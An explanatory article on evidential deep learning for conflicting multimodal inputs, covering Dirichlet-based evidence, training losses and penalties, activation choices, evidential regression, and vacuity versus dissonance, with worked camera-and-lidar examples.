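# Evidential Learning for Conflicting Multimodal Inputs and Prediction Reliability

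## The problem of disagreeing modalities and the basic terms

Evidential learning is a way of training neural networks for classification. While a conventional network outputs a probability for each class, an evidential network outputs a non-negative number, called evidence, that represents how much the input supports that class. These numbers determine both the prediction and how much support it has. Researchers have extended the method to systems with several inputs, such as a vehicle with a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), or a hospital that has both a scan and a clinical note for a patient. Each source of input about a case is called a modality or, in much of the literature, a view.

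Suppose a vehicle approaching a crossing must classify the object ahead as a pedestrian, cyclist or car. The camera indicates a pedestrian, but the lidar indicates a cyclist. The system needs to output a decision and an estimate of how far to rely on it, so that the vehicle can slow down or take another reading when the estimate is low.

*Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2024) made this pair of outputs a task in its own right. According to the paper, most earlier work tried to eliminate conflicting cases. Some methods deleted cases with inconsistent modalities from the dataset, and others replaced the inconsistent modality with one from a better-matched case. The paper's example is a set of food reviews in which the text is about a sauce and the pictures show a burger. Deletion is a sensible way to clean a training set, but a vehicle on the road still has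 to respond to what is in front of it when its inputs conflict.

A case is aligned when all its modalities belong to the same class, and conflicting when at least one of them does not or is corrupted. Xu and colleagues distinguish two causes of conflict. A noisy modality, such as the image from a camera with mud on its lens, belongs to no class, and a good network should find little evidence in it. An unaligned modality is a clean reading of something else, as when the camera captures a pedestrian but the lidar return comes from a cyclist behind them. Noise is easier to handle because the system can rely on the other sensor. When a modality is unaligned, both sensors appear to be working, and nothing in either reading shows which one is wrong.

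Giving each sensor a fixed weight does not solve the problem of disagreement between sensors, because the better source changes from case to case. For example, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Trusted Multi-View Classification* that a magnetic resonance image may be enough to diagnose one patient, while another needs a positron emission scan.

### Why a softmax probability is not enough

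Most classification networks end in a softmax layer. The network computes a raw score for each class, and softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one. The results depend only on the differences between scores. Raw scores of (0, 0, 0) and (8, 8, 8) both give each class a probability of one third, so softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which might have carried information about the amount of support.

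A simpler system might distinguish only pedestrians and cyclists. In thick fog, neither sensor picks up anything useful, and a sensible network outputs 0.5 for each class. On a clear day, the camera network gives 0.98 to pedestrian and the lidar network gives 0.98 to cyclist, so their average is also 0.5 for each class. The two situations call for different responses, because in fog the vehicle needs a better view, while on the clear day it needs to check whether its sensors are detecting the same object. Adding "car" as a third class makes the outputs differ (one third each in fog, against 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 on the clear day), but the clear-day output now matches what a single network might output for a sharp picture of somebody pushing a bicycle, where the sensors agree and the classes overlap.

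A designer could make the disagreement visible by keeping the two softmax outputs side by side instead of averaging them. But this would not show how much support each output has, because softmax probabilities are often high even when there is very little. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, illustrated this with a single image of a handwritten 1, which they slowly rotated. A small conventional network, LeNet, classified the image as a 2 at rotations between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers. Their evidential network lowered its class probabilities and raised its uncertainty beyond about 50 degrees.

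A single probability distribution over outcomes cannot distinguish knowing the odds from being ignorant of them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and regards every possible bias as equally likely, averages over the biases and also arrives at one half. The statistician Ronald Fisher had earlier insisted that these are different states of knowledge. A distribution over the possible biases captures the difference, and an evidential network outputs this kind of second-order distribution.

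### Kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or from overlap between the classes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the answer to the second in a dictionary. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for somebody who knew the true class probabilities for the given input.

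Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for the given input, so adding a sensor can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show with a small diagram that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available. For example, a pedestrian and a cyclist seen head-on may look alike to a camera but quite different in depth. Adding lidar would then remove uncertainty that extra photographs could not. However, a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

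In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different things. Some define epistemic uncertainty by the density of the training data, others by the variance of predictions or the information gained about the model's parameters, and these quantities need not agree.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and proves that the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual definition, "the part that more data removes". The proof uses a small example in which a hidden coin toss fixes the label of every type B input. All the training data is of type A, where labels are random and independent of the toss. The usual measure, the mutual information between the hidden quantity and the label, counts all the uncertainty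 about type B labels as epistemic, yet no amount of type A data reduces it, while one labelled example of type B removes it completely. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data can be collected, and recordings from a fleet that operates its sensors only in daylight may not reduce some of the uncertainty that arises at night.

Conflict does not fit neatly under either heading. Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest that inconsistency could count as a further source of uncertainty beside chance and ignorance, though they mean a mismatch between a model and its data more than one between sensors. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes vacuity, caused by too little evidence, from discord, caused by evidence that supports different conclusions. Here, conflict between modalities means confident disagreement,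 where two modalities each supply ample evidence but favour different classes. Two sensors in fog that weakly favour different classes hardly conflict in this sense.

Some papers instead define conflict as a property of the data. In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026), a conflict exists when the views of one instance are semantically inconsistent, regardless of what a network predicts from them. A case can meet one definition and not the other. If the lidar has picked up a cyclist behind the pedestrian but its network misreads the shape, both networks may report a pedestrian, and their outputs won't show the conflict in the data. Confident disagreement can also have causes other than misalignment, such as an ordinary mistake by one network on a perfectly aligned case. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and try to reduce it during training.

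### Belief mass, vacuity and base rate

The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory. Ordinary probability divides one unit of belief among individual classes, while Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign belief to a set of classes. For example, a blurred upright figure might justify assigning 0.6 to the set {pedestrian, cyclist} without specifying how to divide it between the two. Belief assigned to the set of all classes represents ignorance, since it favours no class over another.

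Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, puts this into a form that a neural network can easily produce. Its general version keeps the intermediate sets, but evidential classifiers normally use a simpler one that assigns belief only to single classes or to the whole set. The share assigned to class k is its belief mass, bₖ. The share assigned to the whole set, and so to no particular class, is the vacuity, u, which many papers call the uncertainty mass. The belief masses and the vacuity add up to one and together form an opinion.

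An opinion also carries a base rate aₖ for each class, meaning the probability one would give that class before seeing any evidence. To turn an opinion into ordinary probabilities, subjective logic shares out the vacuity according to the base rates:

Pₖ = bₖ + aₖu

With no evidence, the predicted probabilities equal the base rates. Evidential classifiers usually set every base rate to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Equal base rates are wrong at a crossing where cyclists are rare, but the resulting error shrinks as evidence comes in and the vacuity falls.

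The last term is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over class probabilities. If each possible set of probabilities for pedestrian, cyclist and car is a loaded three-sided die, the Dirichlet distribution describes which dice a factory tends to produce. It has one parameter αₖ per class, and its density at a particular die (p₁, …, p_K) is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(αₖ−1). If every parameter equals one, all dice are equally likely. As the parameters grow, the dice cluster more tightly around the average die, whose probability for class k is αₖ divided by the sum of the parameters.

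### From evidence to an opinion

The conversion takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let eₖ be the evidence for class k, and set each Dirichlet parameter to αₖ = eₖ + 1. Let S be the sum of these parameters, which equals the total evidence plus K. Then:

- belief mass: bₖ = eₖ / S
- vacuity: u = K / S
- expected probability: pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S

The third line agrees with the earlier formula for Pₖ, because an equal share of the vacuity is (1/K) × (K/S) = 1/S. The "+ 1" represents the uniform base rate, because each αₖ starts at 1 before the network adds any evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, αₖ = bₖW/u + aₖW, where W is the weight of the prior. Setting W = K with equal base rates recovers the simple rule.

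In statistics, Dirichlet parameters often come from counts, with each observation of a class adding one to that class's parameter. The network's evidence plays the same role in the formulas, but it is the non-negative output of a final layer rather than a count, and training alone determines its size.

Suppose the camera's evidence for pedestrian, cyclist and car is (27, 0, 0) and the lidar's is (0, 27, 0). The table below compares the resulting opinions with three other cases. The balanced case comes from Han and colleagues, and the weak-lead case comes from Gao and colleagues.

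| Case | Evidence | S | Belief masses | Vacuity | Expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.933, 0.033, 0.033 |
| Lidar | 0, 27, 0 | 30 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 0.033, 0.933, 0.033 |
| No evidence | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Balanced | 5, 5, 5 | 18 | 0.278, 0.278, 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Weak lead | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.227, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.682 | 0.455, 0.273, 0.273 |

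The empty case and the balanced case have the same expected probabilities, so a softmax output would be the same for both. Vacuity is 1 in the empty case and 0.167 in the balanced case. Despite the low vacuity, Han and colleagues rightly describe the balanced case as highly uncertain, because its evidence doesn't favor any class. This uncertainty, called dissonance, comes from similar belief in competing classes and has to be measured separately from vacuity.

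Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. Sensoy and colleagues work through a ten-class problem in which 40 units of evidence for one class give it a belief mass of 0.8 and leave a vacuity of 0.2. With three classes, 12 units produce the same values. The same vacuity on two tasks therefore need not reflect the same amount of evidence.

In the vehicle's case, each opinion is unremarkable on its own, with low vacuity and a clear favourite. The problem appears only when one compares them. The degree of conflict, a number from 0 to 1, measures how far two opinions are both confident and opposed. A fusion rule, such as Dempster's, then combines them into one opinion.

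The example also shows why low vacuity differs from reliability, if reliability means the probability that a prediction is correct. Xu and colleagues use the word for one minus the vacuity, which is 0.9 for both the camera and the lidar. But the object cannot be both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so the probabilities that the two predictions are correct can add up to at most one. The expected probabilities also exceed this limit, with a sum of 1.87. This does not show that either network is badly trained. The camera may well be right in 93 per cent of all the cases in which it reports this much evidence, but far less often when the lidar confidently predicts a different class, so an estimate of reliability has to take the other modality into account.

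### Two standards for an estimate of reliability

The field mostly judges such estimates by AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case (here, for example, a correct prediction) above a random negative one, and chance level is 0.5. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, nine in ten predictions with a stated reliability of 0.9 are correct. A score can do well on either measure without doing well on the other. For example, halving every stated reliability doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but a score that was well calibrated no longer is.

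### Where the method comes from

Arthur Dempster introduced the underlying theory in 1967 for statistical inference, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Jøsang published on subjective logic from 1997. These theories took the masses as inputs, whatever their origin, and did not need neural networks. In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues trained a network to learn the evidence from labelled data. Part of the appeal was that an evidential network needs only a single pass to estimate uncertainty. Gao and colleagues point out that the main alternatives, Bayesian networks and ensembles, generally have to run a model several times or train several models.

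In 2021, Han and colleagues extended the approach to several modalities, using one evidential network for each and Dempster's rule to combine their opinions. They were mainly concerned with poor-quality inputs, such as data from an abnormal sensor. In 2024, Xu and colleagues turned to confident disagreement. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification*, still name inconsistent and conflicting sources as the setting for their method, and criticise existing systems for weighting the modalities by hand. In 2026, *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* said that this line of research had given conflict limited attention. Papers often say this about their own subject, and Xu and colleagues had already addressed conflict directly, but the literature on confident disagreement is younger than the literature on noise.

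## Training a network to report evidence for each class

An evidential classifier differs from an ordinary one only in its output layer and its training loss. Sensoy and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which leaves positive raw scores unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the evidence is never negative. If the camera network computes raw scores of (27, −3, −8) for pedestrian, cyclist and car, its evidence is (27, 0, 0). Adding 1 to each value gives the Dirichlet parameters (28, 1, 1), with a sum S of 30, as in the earlier example.

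Training sets contain no labels for evidence. An annotator marks a picture as showing a pedestrian, but doesn't record whether the picture provides 5 units of evidence for that class or 27. The loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce, therefore has to compare a Dirichlet distribution with a single class label. Through that comparison, the network indirectly learns how much evidence to report.

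### Losses for a Dirichlet output

An ordinary classifier minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true class. An evidential network outputs a distribution over many possible sets of probabilities, so a designer has to choose how to average over them. Sensoy and colleagues derived three losses, in which α_true is the Dirichlet parameter of the true class:

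- log loss: log S − log α_true
- expected cross-entropy: ψ(S) − ψ(α_true)
- expected squared error: the sum over classes of (yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)

Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and pₖ is the expected probability αₖ/S. In the loaded-dice factory analogy, the log loss takes the logarithm of the average die's probability for the true class. The expected cross-entropy takes the logarithm for each die and then averages, so it also penalizes dice that vary widely. The squared error has one term for the distance between the average die and the label, and another for the variance of the dice.

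The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers it has a convenient property: ψ(n + 1) − ψ(n) = 1/n. The expected cross-entropy of the camera's output is then a sum of fractions. If the object is a pedestrian, α_true is 28 and the loss is

ψ(30) − ψ(28) = 1/28 + 1/29 ≈ 0.07

If the object is a cyclist, α_true is 1 and the loss is

ψ(30) − ψ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/29 ≈ 3.96

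Sensoy and colleagues preferred the squared error because, in their experiments, the other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and somewhat less stable results. Most multimodal work has nevertheless used the expected cross-entropy. A recent example is *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which predicts mental health conditions from several views of the data.

### The penalty on evidence for wrong classes

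The expected cross-entropy rewards evidence for the true class, but *Trusted Multi-view Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2024) points out that it does not ensure low evidence for the wrong ones. For a picture of a pedestrian, evidence of (270, 5, 0) gives a loss of about 0.03, lower than the 0.07 for (27, 0, 0), even though it includes five units of evidence for a cyclist. The network can reduce the loss by adding evidence for the true class instead of removing evidence for the wrong ones.

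Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The calculation sets the parameter of the true class to one, so that correct evidence costs nothing, and measures how far the remaining distribution is from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, in which every parameter equals one. If α̃ₖ are the altered parameters and S̃ is their sum, the penalty is

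KL = log[Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) × Γ(α̃₁) × … × Γ(α̃_K))] + Σₖ (α̃ₖ − 1)[ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(S̃)]

where Γ is the gamma function, equal to (n − 1)! for a whole number n. If pedestrian is the true class, the camera's parameters (28, 1, 1) become (1, 1, 1) and the penalty is zero. If cyclist is the true class, they stay at (28, 1, 1). The first term is then log[29! / (2! × 27!)] = log 406 ≈ 6.01. The second is 27 × [ψ(28) − ψ(30)] ≈ −1.90, and the penalty is their sum, about 4.11.

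The table compares the camera's output with an output of no evidence at all.

| Evidence | True class | Log loss | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | pedestrian | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | any | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 27, 0, 0 | cyclist | 3.40 | 3.96 | 1.81 | 4.11 |

These losses determine when the network does better to give a confident output. Suppose it can give either of the two outputs to a group of similar images. With the expected cross-entropy alone, (27, 0, 0) has the lower average loss if pedestrian is correct for more than about 63 per cent of them. With the full penalty, the loss for a confident error is 8.07 and the threshold rises to about 82 per cent. The same 27 units of evidence can therefore correspond to quite different error rates, depending on how heavily the designer weights the penalty.

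Early in training almost every output is wrong, so a strong penalty would push the network towards giving no evidence for anything. Sensoy and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the penalty by min(1, t/10), where t is the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The penalty starts near zero and reaches full strength at the tenth epoch.

The gradual start can greatly affect accuracy. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With the gradual schedule, the original method reached an accuracy of 88.5 per cent and their modified version reached 90.1 per cent. When they kept the penalty at full weight throughout training, accuracy fell to 75.0 per cent for the original method and to 13.1 per cent, barely better than guessing, for the modified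 version.

### One label for several modalities

*Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) trains all modalities together by summing the loss for each modality and the loss for the fused opinion. *Multiview Manifold Evidential Fusion for PolSAR Image Classification* (2025) does the same with two representations of a radar image, and applies both the expected cross-entropy and the KL penalty to each. The separate losses train each network to produce a sensible opinion on its own, whereas a loss on the fused output alone might let a weak modality rely on a strong one.

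In unaligned cases, this arrangement can penalize a network for a correct reading. The annotator labels the case, and every modality inherits that label. If the label is "pedestrian" but the lidar return comes from a cyclist behind the pedestrian, the lidar network incurs the full loss of 8.07 for correctly identifying the cyclist. A few such cases probably do little harm, because clean examples of cyclists outnumber them. Many such cases will lower the evidence that the lidar network gives to real cyclists. Some methods add a loss on the conflict between the opinions, but that doesn't correct the label.

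### Activation functions and the zero-evidence problem

ReLU is an odd choice for an output layer, because it discards every negative score. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that this can stop an evidential network from learning. Training changes the network's parameters in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of them. For the log loss, the gradient at the raw score of class k is

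(1/S − yₖ/αₖ) × (slope of the activation function)

When all the raw scores for an example are negative, ReLU's slope is zero for every class, so the gradient is also zero. The network then learns nothing from the example's label, even though it has the most to learn from examples for which it has no evidence.

The KL penalty cannot help, because it only pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Pandey and Yu argue that it makes the problem worse by moving more examples into the region where learning stops.

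They demonstrated the problem with four handwritten digits. A small network with softmax soon classified all four correctly. The same network with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss learned two, assigned zero evidence to the other two and remained at 50 per cent accuracy. Sensoy and colleagues had little reason to notice the problem, because their method had matched or exceeded the accuracy of a softmax network in their tests on handwritten digits and five categories of photograph.

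Two smoother activation functions avoid an exact zero. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), approaches a straight line for large scores, while the exponential function, eˣ, keeps getting steeper. Pandey and Yu proved that the exponential gives larger updates than softplus when all the raw scores are negative. The advantage there is modest, because the exponential's slope is 1 + eˣ times that of softplus, which is less than double for a negative score.

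The difference is much larger for confident mistakes. Suppose the camera network outputs (27, 0, 0) for a cyclist. The bracketed factor for pedestrian is 1/30. Softplus has a slope of about one at this level of evidence, so its gradient is about 0.03. The slope of the exponential equals the evidence, so its gradient is 27/30, or 0.9. A network with softplus or ReLU therefore corrects such a mistake slowly, and its correction slows further as the mistake gets larger.

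Pandey and Yu also proposed a remedy called RED. It uses the exponential activation and adds the term −u × log(e_true) to the loss, where e_true is the evidence for the true class and u is the vacuity, treated as a constant when calculating the gradient. The gradient of this term with respect to the true class's raw score is −u, so it is strongest when the network has no evidence and weakens as evidence accumulates. The table gives their test accuracies on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

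| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Log loss | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The choice of loss explains most of the variation. The expected squared error can never exceed 2, however severe the mistake, and Pandey and Yu attribute the weak results in the first row to this limit. Sensoy and colleagues rejected the other losses because they produced inflated belief masses, not because of their accuracy, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Pandey and Yu's finding is still a good reason to prefer the expected cross-entropy when there are many classes. With that loss and the exponential activation, RED adds very little.

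Pandey and Yu trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the penalty at full strength and counted the training images that ended with a vacuity of at least 0.99. The count was all 50,000 with ReLU, 29,483 with softplus, and 48,318 with the exponential, although the theory predicts that the exponential should do better than softplus. RED reduced the count to 30. These results show that the exponential activation alone does not keep examples away from zero evidence under a strong penalty.

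Chen and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the activation function. On CIFAR-10, with a squared-error loss and no KL penalty, softplus gave an accuracy of 90.1 per cent, against 89.8 for the exponential and 83.6 for ReLU. It was also the best at separating familiar images from those of six unrelated datasets. They argue that the exponential exaggerates differences between raw scores, much as softmax does, and so loses information about the overall level of support. Pandey and Yu ran a similar test of separation, with networks trained on CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The exponential did better there, with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.81 for softplus and 0.87 for a plain softmax network. Whether softplus or the exponential works better seems to depend on the number of classes and the rest of the loss, but ReLU came last in both comparisons.

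In a multimodal system, the zero-evidence problem harms fusion as well as accuracy. If training has stalled on some kinds of lidar reading, the lidar network will later output high vacuity for similar readings, and a fusion rule will treat them as uninformative even if they are clear.

### The prior weight

The "+ 1" in αₖ = eₖ + 1 is also a choice, which comes from setting the prior weight W to the number of classes K. Chen and colleagues show the problem this can cause with an example of 100 classes. If a network outputs 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the other 99, that class gets a probability of only 101/200, or about one half.

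They leave W free, which changes the expected probability to

pₖ = (eₖ + W/K) / (total evidence + W)

and the vacuity to W divided by the same denominator. With W = 10, the probability in the 100-class example rises to about 0.91. If W were zero, only the proportions of the evidence would matter, and the level of support would drop out as it does in softmax. A large W makes the level matter more. Chen and colleagues chose the value on validation data, and settled on W/K = 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for handwritten digits.

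The prior weight affects comparisons between modalities. With 27 units of evidence, the camera's vacuity is 0.1 if W/K is 1 and about 0.01 if W/K is 0.1. If a designer tunes the camera and lidar networks separately, a difference in W/K alone could make one network's vacuity about ten times lower than the other's, although retraining would also change the evidence.

Chen and colleagues also dropped the variance part of the squared error, because it rewards more evidence without limit, and the KL penalty, because it pushes all evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. They argue that a hard-to-read 3 may look somewhat like an 8, so a good network should find some evidence for 8. They measured how well the network separated familiar from unfamiliar images by the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how well the vacuity ranks the images. The three changes together raised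 the average score from 82.3 to 85.5.

Most of the gain came from removing the penalty. Restoring it to the final method lowered performance by 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for restoring the variance term and 0.3 for fixing the prior weight W at K. The last difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the argument for tuning W is stronger than the experimental evidence for it.

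With the penalty, the original method gave unfamiliar images an average of 29 units of evidence. Without it, the average was 471, and in Chen and colleagues' final method it was 302. In a ten-class problem with W = K, 29 units leave a vacuity of about 0.26, but 471 leave only 0.02. The ranking improved because familiar images gained even more evidence, but the prediction for an unfamiliar image, taken alone, now looks almost certain. This hardly matters if a threshold is set on one network's scores, but it matters a lot in a multimodal system, because a fusion rule uses the vacuity itself and would give nearly full weight to a sensor with unfamiliar input.

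The penalty also helped when Chen and colleagues added random noise to the test images. At a moderate noise level, the model classified 45.7 per cent of them correctly with the penalty and 44.2 per cent without it. The penalty also made the model better at detecting which images were noisy. Noisy modalities are one of the two main causes of conflict, so there is more reason to keep the penalty in multimodal systems than the single-image results suggest.

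### A more flexible output distribution

When a network has evidence of (27, 27, 0), its Dirichlet distribution has a single peak, at the die that gives pedestrian and cyclist equal probability. This suits a figure that truly falls between the two classes. If the figure is clearly one or the other but the evidence doesn't show which, the distribution would need two peaks, one near pedestrian and one near cyclist.

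Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replaced the Dirichlet with a more general distribution that can have several peaks. Their network has three output heads:

- α, one positive number per class, from an exponential activation
- p, a set of class probabilities, from a softmax
- τ, a single positive number, from softplus

The result is a mixture of K Dirichlet distributions. Component k has weight pₖ and parameters α, with τ added to the entry for class k. A large τ separates the components' peaks. If τ = 1 and p is proportional to α, the mixture reduces to the ordinary Dirichlet distribution.

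Suppose the camera outputs α = (2, 2, 1), τ = 20 and p close to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The mixture is then half Dirichlet(22, 2, 1) and half Dirichlet(2, 22, 1), and its expected probabilities are (0.48, 0.48, 0.04). An ordinary Dirichlet distribution with parameters (12, 12, 1) has the same expected probabilities. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the classes. This sum is about 0.33 for the mixture and 0.02 for the single Dirichlet, because the mixture's two peaks lie far apart.

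The expected probability in this model is (αₖ + τpₖ)/(Σα + τ). This has the same form as the formula with an adjustable prior weight, with τ in place of W and p in place of the base rates. Chen and colleagues tune one prior weight for a whole dataset, whereas Yoon and Kim's network learns a weight and a set of base rates for every input. Yoon and Kim's formula can also be read as a weighted average of an evidential prediction and a softmax prediction, with τ controlling the weight of the softmax prediction.

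Training minimises the expected squared error under the new distribution plus a second squared error between p and the label. Both have exact formulas, so training needs no random sampling. Yoon and Kim use spectral normalisation instead of a KL penalty. It limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, which indirectly restrains α.

Yoon and Kim illustrated the benefit using clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary evidential network assigned largely overlapping levels of epistemic uncertainty to ambiguous digits and clothing. The flexible version assigned low uncertainty to clear digits, higher uncertainty to ambiguous digits and the highest to clothing. They also report that it performed best among the methods they compared on datasets with rare classes and on noisy data. None of these tests combined multiple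 inputs. The usual multimodal fusion rules require one belief mass per class and a vacuity, and converting the flexible version's mixture into that form would discard its separate peaks.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

Some tasks require predicting a number, such as the distance to the pedestrian. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini et al., 2019) adapts the method to these tasks. It assumes that measurements follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ², and trains the network to output a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the two. This distribution has the same role as the Dirichlet in classification.

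As *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) describes it, the change increases the number of outputs from one to four. They are γ, which can be any number, ν and β, which must be positive, and α, which must exceed one. The prediction and its uncertainty follow directly:

- predicted value: γ
- aleatoric uncertainty, the expected noise variance: β/(α − 1)
- epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the unknown mean: β/(ν(α − 1))

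The parameter ν acts like a count of observations supporting the prediction, since a larger ν lowers the epistemic variance and leaves the aleatoric variance unchanged. If the camera network outputs γ = 20 metres, ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 8, the aleatoric variance is 4 square metres and the epistemic variance is 2 square metres.

Training maximises the probability of the measured value under the network's output. Averaging over the unknown mean and variance gives a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. It has 2α degrees of freedom, centre γ and squared width β(1 + ν)/(να). A second loss term penalises evidence in proportion to the error, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. *DeepUQ* (2024) divides the error in this term by the width of the t distribution.

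A serious weakness of this loss is that its data term fixes the total variance but not how much of it is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. The parameters β and ν affect the fit only through the width, and different pairs can give the same width. With α = 3, both (ν = 2, β = 8) and (ν = 1, β = 6) give a squared width of 4, so they fit every measurement equally well. The first pair splits the total variance of 6 into 4 aleatoric and 2 epistemic, and the second splits it into 3 and 3. The split therefore depends on the penalty and on incidental details of training. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites Meinert and colleagues, who found that the loss has a degenerate optimum and suspected that its practical success is an artefact of optimisation.

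*Trustworthy Multimodal Regression with Mixture of Normal-inverse Gamma Distributions* (2021) extends the approach to several modalities. Its method estimates an uncertainty for each modality and for the fused prediction, and adds a pseudo modality to capture information that the inputs provide only in combination.

A simple way to combine two normal-inverse-gamma distributions is to multiply their densities, which treats the modalities as independent sources. The product has the same form, with these parameters:

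- γ = (ν₁γ₁ + ν₂γ₂)/(ν₁ + ν₂)
- ν = ν₁ + ν₂
- α = α₁ + α₂ + 3/2
- β = β₁ + β₂ + ν₁ν₂(γ₁ − γ₂)²/(2(ν₁ + ν₂))

The fused prediction is an average weighted by ν, so the modality with more evidence has more influence. The last term of β grows with the square of the disagreement between the predictions. Suppose the lidar network outputs γ = 26 metres, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 2, while the camera network predicts 20 metres. The fused β is 34, and the aleatoric and epistemic variances are about 5.2 and 0.9. If the lidar prediction had also been 20 metres, β would have been 10 and the variances about 1.5 and 0.3.

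Disagreement thus raises the fused uncertainty without a separate measure of conflict. But most of the increase appears as noise, even when the sensors disagree because they detected different objects. The fused prediction is 24 metres, where neither sensor detected anything.

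## Measuring lack of evidence and conflict separately

In the distance example, most of the disagreement between the camera and the lidar ended up as extra noise in the fused estimate. A classifier outputs evidence for each class, so a system can measure missing evidence and contradictory evidence separately and respond to them differently.

### Vacuity and dissonance

Vacuity, K/S, depends only on the total amount of evidence. Dissonance also depends on how evenly that evidence is divided, and its building block is the balance between two belief masses:

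Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ) = 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

The balance is 1 when the two masses are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. The dissonance of the whole opinion is then

diss = Σᵢ bᵢ × [Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ)] / [Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ]

The fraction is the average balance between class i and the other classes, weighted by the other classes' belief masses. If only two classes have nonzero belief, the formula reduces to twice the smaller belief mass. For example, a camera network with evidence (18, 9, 0) for pedestrian, cyclist and car has belief masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so its dissonance is 0.6.

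*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between lack of evidence and conflict with three sets of Dirichlet parameters. Entropy, shown in the table as a share of its maximum, measures how spread out the expected probabilities are.

| Dirichlet parameters | Expected probabilities | Entropy | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
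| 50, 1, 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy is the same in the last two rows, but vacuity and dissonance put them at opposite extremes.

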